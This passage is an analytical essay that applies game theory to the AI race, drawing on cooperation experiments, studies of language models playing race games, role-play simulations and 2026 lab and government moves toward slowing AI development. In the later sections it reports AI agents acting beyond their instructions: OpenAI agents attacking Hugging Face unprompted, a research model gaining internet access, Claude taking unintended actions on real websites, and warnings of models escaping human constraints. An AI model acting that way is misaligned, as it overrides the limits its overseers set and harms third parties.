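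Because shops can switch agents off, they don't need a punishment that lasts forever. With δ at 0.9, a single round of joint deployment lowers an offender's payoff by 3.6 in present value, more than the 3 it gained by deploying alone for a round. Both shops could then return to tools. A short punishment also limits the harm from a false alarm, such as mistaking the night shift for an agent. But if the other shop can hide its agents for several rounds, the punishment has to last longer. Punishing also means deploying more agents, so customers may suffer from the mistakes that restraint was supposed to prevent.

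This arrangement is much less practical for thousands of shops. If each of 10,000 shops had a one-in-1,000 chance of breaking the agreement in a given month, about ten would break it every month. The agreement would collapse almost immediately if everyone deployed after any violation, but ignoring a few violations would give each shop a reason to commit one.

The drone case has few players but a harder problem with timing. An army can change its rule that a person must approve each strike, and the change would not show up in satellite photographs. If its rival learns of the change only when the shooting starts, the rival may have no later round in which to respond, in which case repetition does not support restraint.

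## Checking the answer against experiments and simulations

When rivals interact repeatedly, theory allows both lasting restraint and a permanent race. Experiments can show which outcome people tend to choose and what influences that choice. Researchers have run many experiments on the prisoner's dilemma but far fewer on chicken, and only a few recent studies examine situations that resemble a race over AI.

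### Repeated prisoner's dilemmas in the laboratory

In a typical experiment, two people play a prisoner's dilemma for real money, and after each round a random draw decides whether they play another. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) pooled data from many such experiments in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* and found that people were more likely to cooperate when cooperation could be an equilibrium. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, they found that when cooperation couldn't be an equilibrium, it declined with experience and settled at a low level.

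Being an equilibrium isn't enough, because defecting in every round is an equilibrium too. *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017) compares first-round cooperation with a stricter threshold for the chance of another round:

(T + P − S − R) / (T − S)

When the chance of another round is above this threshold, a player gains by cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move, even if the other player is equally likely to do the same or to defect every time. The further the chance rises above the threshold, the more people cooperate in the first round.

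In the two retailers' prisoner's dilemma, joint restraint becomes an equilibrium at a δ of 0.43, but the threshold is 0.6. If the retailers behave like the people in these experiments, a δ of 0.5 may well be too low for restraint, even though joint restraint is an equilibrium at that value. The result is also relevant to the stag hunt, because the choice between long-term plans resembles that game.

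More players make cooperation much harder. The table shows results from *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (2021), where x is a dollar amount in the payoffs.

| Players | x | Cooperated in the first round | Cooperated in later rounds | Found everyone else cooperating in the first round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $9 | 47% | 30% | 47% |
| 4 | $9 | 10% | 4% | 0.3% |
| 4 | $1 | 72% | 43% | 41% |
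| 10 | $1 | 46% | 24% | 1% |

Going from two players to four cut first-round cooperation from 47 to 10 percent. Lowering x raised cooperation to 72 percent, so a group of four can cooperate if the payoffs favour it. With ten players, nearly half the people started by cooperating, but all ten members of a group almost never cooperated together.

The two-player games also show how hard it is to restore cooperation once it breaks down. People cooperated 98 percent of the time when both players had cooperated in the previous round, 32 percent when they had cooperated but the other player had defected, and 3 percent when both had defected. If the retailers behave the same way, they will find it much easier to keep their engineers in charge than to bring them back once both shops use agents.

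Members of a large market may cooperate more if they can look up each other's records. *Observations on Cooperation* (2020) describes experiments in which people could see three to six of a partner's past actions, and typically cooperated 50 to 75 percent of the time. But it is much easier to look up a shop's past prices than to find out whether an engineer approved its patches.

In theory, players who know which round is last should defect from the start. But *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) reports that in practice the details of the game significantly affect how much people cooperate at first.

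The players in these experiments all knew the rules and quickly learned how others had behaved. A retailer has to guess how much a competitor earns from AI agents, and may not find out for months that the competitor is using them. The experiments are therefore better evidence of what makes restraint easier or harder than of how often real firms would show restraint.

### Chicken and harmony

People cooperate more in repeated chicken than in a comparable prisoner's dilemma. *A Model of Human Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2013) cites an experiment that compared the two games with these payoffs:

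| | T | R | P | S | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 400 | 300 | 0 | −100 | 100 | 100 |
| Chicken | 300 | 200 | 0 | 100 | 100 | −100 |

The temptation to defect against a cooperator was the same in both games, but the best response to a defector differed. The higher cooperation rate in chicken therefore suggests that people hold back more when retaliation would hurt them. The paper's model predicts cooperation rates of 67 percent in this prisoner's dilemma and 86 percent in chicken. In the usual random equilibrium of the same game of chicken, each player would cooperate only half the time.

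A high rate of cooperation in chicken doesn't always mean that both sides are holding back. If one army always deploys autonomous drones and the other never does, half of the moves are cooperative, but autonomous drones are in the air the whole time.

Players' behavior comes closest to the theory in Harmony games, where joint cooperation is the only equilibrium. In *Institutional Preferences in the Laboratory* (2025), people cooperated 89 to 95 percent of the time in these games, compared with 48 to 56 percent in the others. Even in Harmony games, at least one choice in 20 went against the player's own interest. That rate might be tolerable in online shopping, but less so in deciding whether a person must approve a missile strike.

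### People in a technological race

In July 2026, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han published *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited people online, put them in pairs and asked each to run a company in a race for technological supremacy. The main analysis covers 338 participants.

In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a company forward one step, and Unsafe moved it one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one, so it was expected to last nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

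Choosing Unsafe raised a player's risk of a setback that would wipe out everything the player had earned in the race. The risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group, for a player who always chose Unsafe, and half that for a player who chose Unsafe half the time. Only the winner, or players who tied, could suffer a setback.

A single round is a deadlock, but over a whole race the accumulated risk can make joint Unsafe play worse than joint Safe play. The table shows what players could expect if each had to play Safe in every round or Unsafe in every round. The last column shows the share of participants' choices that were Unsafe from the second round on.

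| Maximum risk | T | R | P | S | Game | Trust needed to choose Safe | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109.4 | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock | No amount is enough | 64% |
| 60% | 48.6 | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Stag hunt | 68% | 56% |
| 90% | 12.2 | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Stag hunt | 3% | 56% |

The race would be a prisoner's dilemma if the maximum risk were between about 13 and 51 percent, but none of the groups was in that range.

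Participants could also change their minds between rounds, which makes it risky to choose Safe every time. Suppose the maximum risk is 90 percent and the race lasts nine rounds. A player facing a rival that always chooses Safe can choose Unsafe in the first round and Safe in the other eight. The player then wins by half a step with only a 10 percent risk of a setback, and can expect about 99 points instead of 59.

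Fernández Domingos and Han therefore also compared plans that respond to the rival. At 90 percent, the only equilibrium among the four plans they studied is to start with Safe and then copy the rival's last move. Against a rival that always chooses Unsafe, a player following this plan stays half a step behind and loses the race, but collects about 17 points without any risk. If the player also chose Unsafe every time, they would tie and the player's expected score would be 7.

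### Why more danger didn't bring more caution

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before collecting data, and these predictions failed. They expected more Safe choices when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but the two groups behaved almost identically. They also expected people who took bigger risks in a separate gambling task to choose Unsafe more often, but found no such link.

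This fits poorly with the theory that a deployer holds back once it bears enough of the harm itself. With groups this small, a true difference of about 6 percentage points could easily have gone unnoticed, but the theory predicts a much larger one. At 60 percent, a player restricted to the two fixed plans needs to be 68 percent sure of the rival before choosing Safe, while at 90 percent the player needs almost no trust.

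The group with a maximum risk of 10 percent did choose Unsafe more often, as expected if risk deters people, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after the analysis accounted for nationality and other personal characteristics. About 69 percent of this group were from South Africa, compared with 23 percent of the group with a maximum risk of 60 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han also added the 10 percent group later, after seeing how the first two groups had behaved.

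The setback is also an unusual form of harm to the player who causes it, because losers don't suffer it. A player who expects to lose can choose Unsafe at no risk, whereas an AI agent that deletes a shop's table of orders hurts the shop whether the shop is ahead of its competitor or behind. The null result is therefore evidence against relying on a distant penalty that falls only on winners. It is weaker evidence about a retailer that bears the loss from each mistake as it happens, and it is no evidence about harm to rivals or customers, which the experiment left out.

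### Matching the rival or catching up?

Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns after the predictions failed, so the patterns they found need to be tested on new data. The clearest pattern was that people tended to follow their rivals. In the fullest model, if a player had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high when the rival had just chosen Unsafe as when the rival had just chosen Safe.

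Some of this may be because some pairs were more reckless than others from the start. In a model that gives each pair its own baseline, the odds are only about 1.3 times as high, and the result just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Still, matching the rival fits a stag hunt. In chicken, a player would become more cautious after the rival chose Unsafe.

The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In one model, if both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and not significant when the model left out the player's first choice of the race (p = 0.113). But after choosing Unsafe, players who were further ahead were slightly more likely to choose it again.

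The experiment shows that competition can keep people taking risks even when they would bear the losses themselves. Participants had two minutes for each decision and could lose only a few pounds, so the experiment can't show how a board of directors would behave when it might lose the company through a bad decision, or how a government would behave with months to deliberate.

### Language models in the same race

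In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had seven language models, several of them small and cheap, play the same race, each against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, the models differed far more from each other than the three human groups did.

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
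| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

The models also responded differently to the danger. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe only 12 to 15 percent of the time at every level of risk. Gemini 3 Flash chose Unsafe every time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, 72 percent of the time when it was 60 percent, and 54 percent of the time when it was 90 percent. Claude Opus 5 almost always chose Unsafe at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. Its overall Unsafe rate of 33 percent suggests it had already switched to Safe at the middle level, where the race first becomes a stag hunt.

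Players with similar averages can behave very differently. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of moves into 11 common patterns. People used all 11, while Claude Opus 5's races all fell into two, both starting with Safe choices on both sides. Replacing people with copies of one model could therefore make a market more predictable, but it could also lead every participant to take the same risk at the same time.

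Changing a model's instructions could affect its play more than anything in the game. In the models that Pham and colleagues tested this way, describing the company's executive as very willing to take risks, instead of very cautious, raised Unsafe play by 51 to 98 percentage points. People's appetite for risk, as measured by the gambling task, made almost no difference to how they played. So a firm that let a model make such decisions would have a lot of control over how cautious the model was, and a rival would have to know the instructions to predict what the model would do.

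It isn't clear that the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in detail only in an eighth model, the small Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time and expected payoffs only 17 percent. When the researchers replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q, the story about the race affected the model's choices if P meant Safe but not if Q did. Stronger models may not fail in these ways, but these failures are a reason not to treat a model's choice of Safe as a considered judgement about risk.

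### The same models in different games

*GT-HarmBench*, the collection that includes the strike drone scenario, tested 15 language models on 1,535 one-off scenarios based on different games, with each model again playing against itself. Across all the games, the models reached the outcome with the highest total payoff 61 percent of the time. The table shows how often they did so in the three main games.

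| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98% | 70% | 92% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% | 91% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% | 91% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% | 54% |
| Average of all 15 | 47% | 57% | 77% |

On average, models did best in chicken, where a clash is the worst outcome for both sides. But knowing the game isn't enough to predict what a particular model will do. In theory, joint restraint should be easier in a stag hunt than in a prisoner's dilemma, yet Claude 4.5 Opus and GPT-5.2 both achieved it less often in the stag hunt.

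Much of the models' restraint came from the story. When the designers removed the story and left only the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, the models defected about 91 percent of the time. A model may therefore give different strategic advice when shown a table of numbers than when given a description of what the drones could do.

In the drone scenario, Claude Opus 4.5 recommended limits and Grok 4.1 Fast recommended acceleration. If two rival defence ministers each followed one of these models, the one following Claude would get the outcome he ranked worst. This danger doesn't show up in self-play, where a model faces a copy of itself. When the designers paired different models, the share of best outcomes fell by 6 percentage points on average, mostly to the disadvantage of the more cooperative models.

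The designers also tested ways of encouraging cooperation on six of the models. A trusted mediator who privately recommended a move to each side helped most, raising the share of best outcomes by 31 percentage points across all the games. But in chicken, two of the methods increased clashes, from 6 percent to 26 percent when the players could exchange messages first, and to 38 percent when they could sign contracts. Models often pressed ahead when told that the other side would give way. This fits the earlier prediction that a player in chicken who trusts its rival to hold back will deploy.

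These results are evidence of how models might advise a leader who has already worked out the payoffs. Every scenario specifies how both sides rank the outcomes, which is the hardest part for real firms and governments to determine. The models also had no business or country at risk.

### Role-playing the race

Human players have also acted out AI races at much greater length. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of a game called Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024. The race is towards AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Two teams play governments, usually the United States and China, and two play technology companies. Each turn, the teams choose policies and divide up their research effort, openly or in secret. A facilitator then decides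 what happens, often with dice.

No team delayed deploying such a system because of an immediate safety concern, even though the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every session. In the few sessions where teams agreed to slow down or develop the system together, defections were common. Sometimes the facilitator privately asked each team whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity chose to cheat. In quite a few sessions, the side losing the race attacked the leader to stop it from finishing.

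The teams also argued about autonomous weapons. American companies were often reluctant to build them, but in quite a few sessions they agreed in return for resources or favourable policies. A company may have its own good reasons to keep people in charge and still change its mind when a government that fears a rival offers something in return.

Secrecy seemed to increase instability. Gruetzemacher and colleagues observed that building up conventional forces, which everyone could see, was sometimes less destabilizing than building up cyber power, which teams could hide.

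This is weak evidence about real governments and companies. The three facilitators helped design the game, ran the sessions and wrote the paper. They filled in report forms for only 17 of the 43 sessions, so much of the account depends on memory. Most sessions included people who worked on AI or were training to, and five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is common. Such players might be more cautious than most, which makes the absence of delays more striking.

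But the design of the game also encouraged the teams to race. Each team had conditions for winning, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the contest as implicitly zero-sum. The session ended the same day, so a team that deployed on the last turn didn't have to live with the consequences or face rivals it had betrayed. Teams that coordinated, or paused before reaching AGI, often got better outcomes, but these successes are hard to interpret because the facilitators' rules and dice determined whether an AI system turned out to be safe.

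The sessions are more useful for finding moves that a two-by-two matrix leaves out. One of the most common was stealing a rival's model or research secrets, which could wipe out a lead in a single turn.

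## Checking the answer against what firms and states do

In 2026, AI companies and governments made real decisions about restraint, with far more to lose than the players in a one-day simulation. What they did can help show which game they were playing, but only where the three games predict different behavior.

| Game | While rivals deploy | What the player offers | What would make it restrain |
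|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Deploys, with regret | A binding agreement | Penalties that also apply to itself |
| Stag hunt | Deploys, with regret | To restrain if others do | Proof that others are restraining |
| Chicken | Holds back | Nothing, and tries to commit first | A rival that has already committed |
| Harmony | Restrains | Restraint without conditions | It already does |
| Deadlock | Deploys, without regret | Talks at most | Only a change in the payoffs |

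A player that deploys while its rivals deploy shows only that it prefers P, the payoff when everyone deploys, to S, the payoff for holding back alone. That preference holds in the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and deadlock. To tell the prisoner's dilemma from the stag hunt, we need to know whether the player would also deploy against a rival that held back. We can't observe this in a race, because no rival holds back.

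We can learn even less from calls for restraint. In the additive model, a rival's restraint makes a player better off by g + e if the player deploys and by l + e if it restrains. Unless these sums are negative, every player in all five games wants its rival to restrain and so has a reason to recommend restraint. It is more useful to look at what a player offers to do itself, on what conditions, and what it would give up.

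### The conditions behind the calls to slow down

In June 2026, Anthropic argued that a pause by one lab would only change who led the field, Quartz (2026) reported. A credible slowdown would need several well-funded labs in different countries to stop under the same conditions and to be able to verify that the others had stopped. This is the reasoning of a player who thinks that one lab's restraint removes little of the danger (q2 − q1 is small) and sets that lab back a lot (l is large).

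Employees of frontier AI companies made a similar argument in July. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI development. It argued that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The statement didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. More than 1,300 people signed it, according to IFP, an American think tank.

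Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) called the labs' situation the classic prisoner's dilemma, because everyone may be safer if all slow down together but a lab that slows alone risks defeat. Those two claims mean that R > P and P > S, which is also true of a stag hunt. Neither shows whether a lab would race if it knew the others had slowed.

One signatory's comment fits the stag hunt better. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement helps establish common knowledge that labs may need to coordinate. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. It can be enough to get players in a stag hunt to cooperate, but it doesn't stop players who would cheat anyway.

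On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face although nobody had asked them to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

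Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe and outside evaluators to confirm that they had. He wasn't proposing to halt training. His plan has three steps: evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the heads of three rival labs voiced support within nine hours. Their promises differed a good deal.

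| Leader | Position on slowing down | Promised without waiting for others | Condition or reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Companies must slow down | Access for outside evaluators | Democracies can slow only by as much as their lead over China |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Agreed on the need to pace | The same access | Safety work needn't wait for a law or an antitrust exemption |
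| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Called the direction correct | Nothing specific | The details need working through |
| Elon Musk, SpaceX | "Dario is right" | Nothing specific | None |

Both promises made by firms are about access, not speed. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's evaluators are to get desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they find. A company that lets evaluators in gives up some secrecy but need not slow its research. In a stag hunt, this access could be very useful because each lab could learn whether the others were keeping their word. In a prisoner's dilemma, evaluators would help only if their findings led to a penalty.

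Epoch AI found a four-month gap between closed models and downloadable ones, the best of which are Chinese. If the American lead over China is also four months, a 25 percent slowdown would use it up in roughly 16 months. After that, Amodei's condition about China would require the democracies to speed up again unless China had also agreed to slow.

China may not find the offer attractive, because the United States stays ahead if both countries slow equally. Anthropic has also argued that democracies must lead in AI and should not squander their advantage. A government that is behind might prefer a race it has some chance of winning to an agreement that keeps it in second place, as the laggard does in some versions of the model by Roussel and colleagues.

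Amodei did suggest smaller agreements, which ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) ranked by difficulty. The easiest would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A shared requirement to test models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. Amodei thinks that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage and could make AI much safer. If he is right, greed is small over that range and a stag hunt is plausible. But a country that expects self-improving AI to turn a lead of a few weeks into dominance would disagree.

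### A poor test of sincerity

David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to shape the rules in their own favour. Only a company in a harmony game, or one that yields in chicken, would be sure to pass this test. A company in a stag hunt can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to go first, because if it slowed down alone it would lose its position and the danger would remain.

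Past conduct is also hard to interpret. Roussel and colleagues list Musk among the signatories of a March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models. Four months later, Musk announced his own AI company, xAI. He may have wanted his competitors to wait while he caught up, which would fit a prisoner's dilemma. Or he may have seen that nobody was pausing and decided not to pause alone, as a player in a stag hunt would.

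Two months after that letter, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Their companies went on building more powerful models. Amodei now says that a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. That argument is reasonable, but it would also suit a company that had needed time to catch up.

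Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence than words. Suppose we think a lab is equally likely to be in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. A lab in a stag hunt has a 90 percent chance of calling for joint restraint, and one in a prisoner's dilemma has an 80 percent chance, since the call requires no sacrifice and might slow its rivals. Hearing the call raises the probability of a stag hunt only from 50 to 53 percent. Now suppose a lab in a stag hunt has a 60 percent chance of opening itself to evaluators who can publish freely, and one in a prisoner's dilemma has a 20 percent chance. Seeing a lab do so raises the probability of a stag hunt from 50 to 75 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show why giving evaluators access could be stronger evidence than four endorsements of restraint.

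### OpenAI stops and starts again

OpenAI has also stopped work unilaterally. According to Axios, Altman said that the Hugging Face attack forced the company to pause training. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. From 20 September to 1 October, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access, as the company explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November.

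The best case for harmony starts with OpenAI's September pause, but the pause is weak evidence about whether OpenAI would hold back for a year. OpenAI didn't wait for its competitors to stop, so it must have expected to gain more from fixing the fault than it would lose by falling behind. The pause lasted 11 days, though, which is less than a tenth of a four-month lead. A company in a prisoner's dilemma would also stop for that long to repair something that might wreck its own project.

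OpenAI may have had other reasons to stop. It reported the Medicare breach to the Australian government in September, and a company facing new regulation benefits from looking careful. This motive still fits the harmony game, because the threat of regulation adds to the harm the company itself bears.

The limits on what agents can do lasted longer than the pause. OpenAI's frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. In October, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after Claude took unintended actions on real websites. Both companies acted after their own failures, without needing a treaty.

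This is better evidence about the choice between tools and agents than any of the calls to slow AI development. The two companies seem to have decided that, in tests and training, the harm from giving agents free access to the internet outweighed the competitive gain. But customers pay for agents that can use the internet, so a company that removed this ability from its products would lose sales to rivals. The companies could therefore be in a harmony game over restraint in the laboratory while facing a prisoner's dilemma over the products they sell.

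Outsiders can also mistake a delay in releases for restraint. In August, Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the lull in AI to a yellow flag in Formula One, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. The companies had not formally agreed to the lull. Siegler pointed to a White House plan to vet frontier models before their wide release, so companies may have been waiting to see the rules. Anthropic, for one, had a new internal model that month.

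On 24 November, Axios reported that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. According to Axios, many of them thought the strongest models were too unsafe to release, and some thought training should stop. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

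Keeping a model internal would protect customers and give up revenue, but it isn't full restraint if the company uses the model as an agent in its own research. The company has then still deployed the model and may pull further ahead, which would give its rivals a reason to do the same. Employees who want training to stop are asking for full restraint, but their view shows only how they rank the outcomes, and their employers may rank them differently.

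Sloan (2026) quotes a more demanding position in *Pacing consensus*, from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Pachocki thinks no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at maximum speed for much longer. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until the labs have shared safety standards. This resembles a harmony game in the short term and a stag hunt once each lab has to trust the others to meet the standards.

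### What governments have agreed to

On 29 September, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

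No deadline has passed yet, so the companies have given up very little. The accord would be most useful in a stag hunt, if the auditors' findings reached the other companies and showed them that nobody was cheating. In a prisoner's dilemma, auditors who can't impose penalties would mostly document the cheating. The December commitments concern oversight, and a company could meet them while deploying as many agents as it liked.

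In September, Berkowitz wrote that nobody in China was having the same kind of moment as the American labs. In November, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. China's economic planning agency also said that month that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems.

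If Chinese leaders believe this, it could change the game. In the earlier example with one state slightly ahead, raising the laggard's estimate of C from 2 to 3 made a joint pause stable, as long as the frontrunner knew about the change. But a government that wanted the Americans to slow down while it caught up could publish the same essay. *Qiushi* is written mainly for party officials, which makes an attempt to mislead Americans less likely. The warning still leaves open what China would give up, and whether it would do so before the United States did.

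The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urges the two governments to use their September dialogue on AI to define urgent safety concerns and share research. IFP recommends that the governments write joint guidelines on rapid growth in capability and prepare ways to verify compliance. An agreement on how to verify restraint would be stronger evidence of a stag hunt than another warning, because a country that planned to cheat would have little reason to help create a way to catch it.

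The talks on autonomous weapons are closer to the choice between tools and agents, because they concern whether a person must approve the use of force. On 21 November, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules. Experts have two years to write a text, and the governments haven't decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

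A state in a prisoner's dilemma should want binding rules if inspectors could enforce them, since it would accept limits on itself in order to limit everyone else. A state that resists such rules may instead be in deadlock, a game in which it would rather both sides had autonomous weapons than neither. Or it may doubt that anyone could verify whether a person still approves each strike.

The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, which is expected to begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to an internal memo of 30 November. That is more than a year before the experts' two years are up. The command might be an early commitment intended to make rivals accept American drones, as in chicken, or it might equally be a precaution by a government that would prefer joint limits but doesn't expect to get them. Russia resists binding rules and shows no sign of yielding, which counts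 against chicken.

### What surveys measure

Roussel and colleagues argue that people increasingly see losing control of AI as harmful, which would make a moratorium more likely to last. They cite polling in which 64 percent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is safe. The Future of Life Institute, which conducted the polling, wants such a prohibition. A Reuters/Ipsos poll supported the finding. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 43 percent were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause human extinction, and about 60 percent supported a six-month pause. In February 2026, 63 percent of Americans told the Pew Research Center that AI was advancing too quickly, and only 2 percent said too slowly.

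AI researchers are worried too. In one survey that Roussel and colleagues cite, they put the total chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31 percent.

These figures measure how likely or worrying people find a disaster, but the game also depends on how bad it would be compared with the benefits of winning. A president who sees a 31 percent chance of disaster may still race if losing to a rival seems nearly as bad. Voters' fears affect the payoffs only if leaders share them or expect to lose elections over them. Berkowitz wrote that American legislators had suddenly realised, 51 days before the midterm elections, that they could gain votes by cracking down on AI.

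The polls also leave out the rival's intentions, which matter most in a stag hunt. American labs and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would give China the lead, according to Axios, but they can fear this without knowing what China wants. A more useful survey would ask officials in both countries whether they would prefer joint restraint or being the only side to go ahead, and how likely they think the other side is to hold back. Some officials would give the answers that suit their government, though anonymity might help.

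### Do calls for restraint protect the leaders?

Critics think the leading companies have a simpler motive. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that all his proposals benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them whenever they get in its way. Karpf points out that Anthropic, which was ahead in the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public, wasn't worried enough to delay the sale. OpenAI did decide not to go public in 2026. Altman said it had too much safety work to do, but the company may have had other reasons.

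Karpf also doubts that evaluators inside a company would stay independent. Banks have supervisors working among their staff because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, so an evaluator earning a fifth of that would have a strong reason to apply for one. Karpf compares the plan to Enron's relationship with its auditor, Arthur Andersen. In game terms, he is treating the contest as a prisoner's dilemma, where monitoring is useless without penalties. Amodei partly agrees, since he also wants governments to require every frontier company to let evaluators in.

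Amodei wants the US government to grant competitors an antitrust waiver so they can discuss safety. This raises a related concern, because antitrust rules exist for a reason: companies often harm their customers when they agree to compete less. Constantin notes that the European Union abolished individual exemptions of this kind in 2004.

A slowdown could save labs money even if AI were perfectly safe. Suppose two labs each spend $10 billion a year trying to overtake each other and end up level. If both agreed to spend $6 billion, each would save $4 billion and neither would fall behind. Each could still gain by secretly spending more, so they face the same kind of prisoner's dilemma as price-fixing companies. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, takes a similarly commercial view, suggesting that spending billions on a race for the most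 capable model may not be the best sales pitch.

The critics and Amodei could therefore agree on how the labs rank the four outcomes but disagree about who would benefit from joint restraint. Fudenberg and Koh, whose model shows that rival firms can sometimes hold back out of self-interest, also mention the worry that government intervention would mainly protect incumbents. One way to judge a proposal is by whom it slows. A limit on the most capable models applies first to the leaders and gives smaller companies a chance to catch up. Requiring expensive audits of every company would be harder on a newcomer than on Anthropic.

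If Anthropic was ahead, as Karpf says, the rivals who endorsed Amodei's essay were asking the leader to slow down, which suits a follower in any of the three games. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thinks the industry's competing incentives could still prevent a slowdown.

On balance, the companies' conduct at the frontier fits a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, while a few limits on agents in tests fit a harmony game. The companies' main condition for slowing down is assurance that others will slow too, which favours the stag hunt, but their requests for government rules favour the prisoner's dilemma. There is little evidence of chicken between the labs, since none has held back for long because a rival was pressing ahead.

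A much better test would be for one lab to slow down for several months in a way its rivals could verify. If there were only two labs and the other kept racing even though it knew about the slowdown, it would be hard to argue that they were in a stag hunt. With five or six labs, the result would be less clear, because each of the others might still be racing out of fear of the rest.

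## Choosing measures that fit the game

No lab has run that test yet, so firms and governments have to choose measures before they are sure which game they are playing. A measure that works in one game may do nothing or backfire in another.

### Prisoner's dilemma: change the payoffs

Reassurance doesn't help in a prisoner's dilemma, so somebody has to make deploying less profitable or restraint more profitable. In the market where v = 2, a = 5, e = 1, and g and l are both 6, a shop does better by 3 if it deploys, whatever the other shop does.

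| Measure | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 | −4 | −7 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Every deployer pays a fine of 2 | 1 | 0 | −6 | −7 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| A lone deployer pays a fine of 4 | −1 | 0 | −4 | −7 | Stag hunt |
| A lone deployer pays 4 to the other shop | −1 | 0 | −4 | −3 | Harmony |
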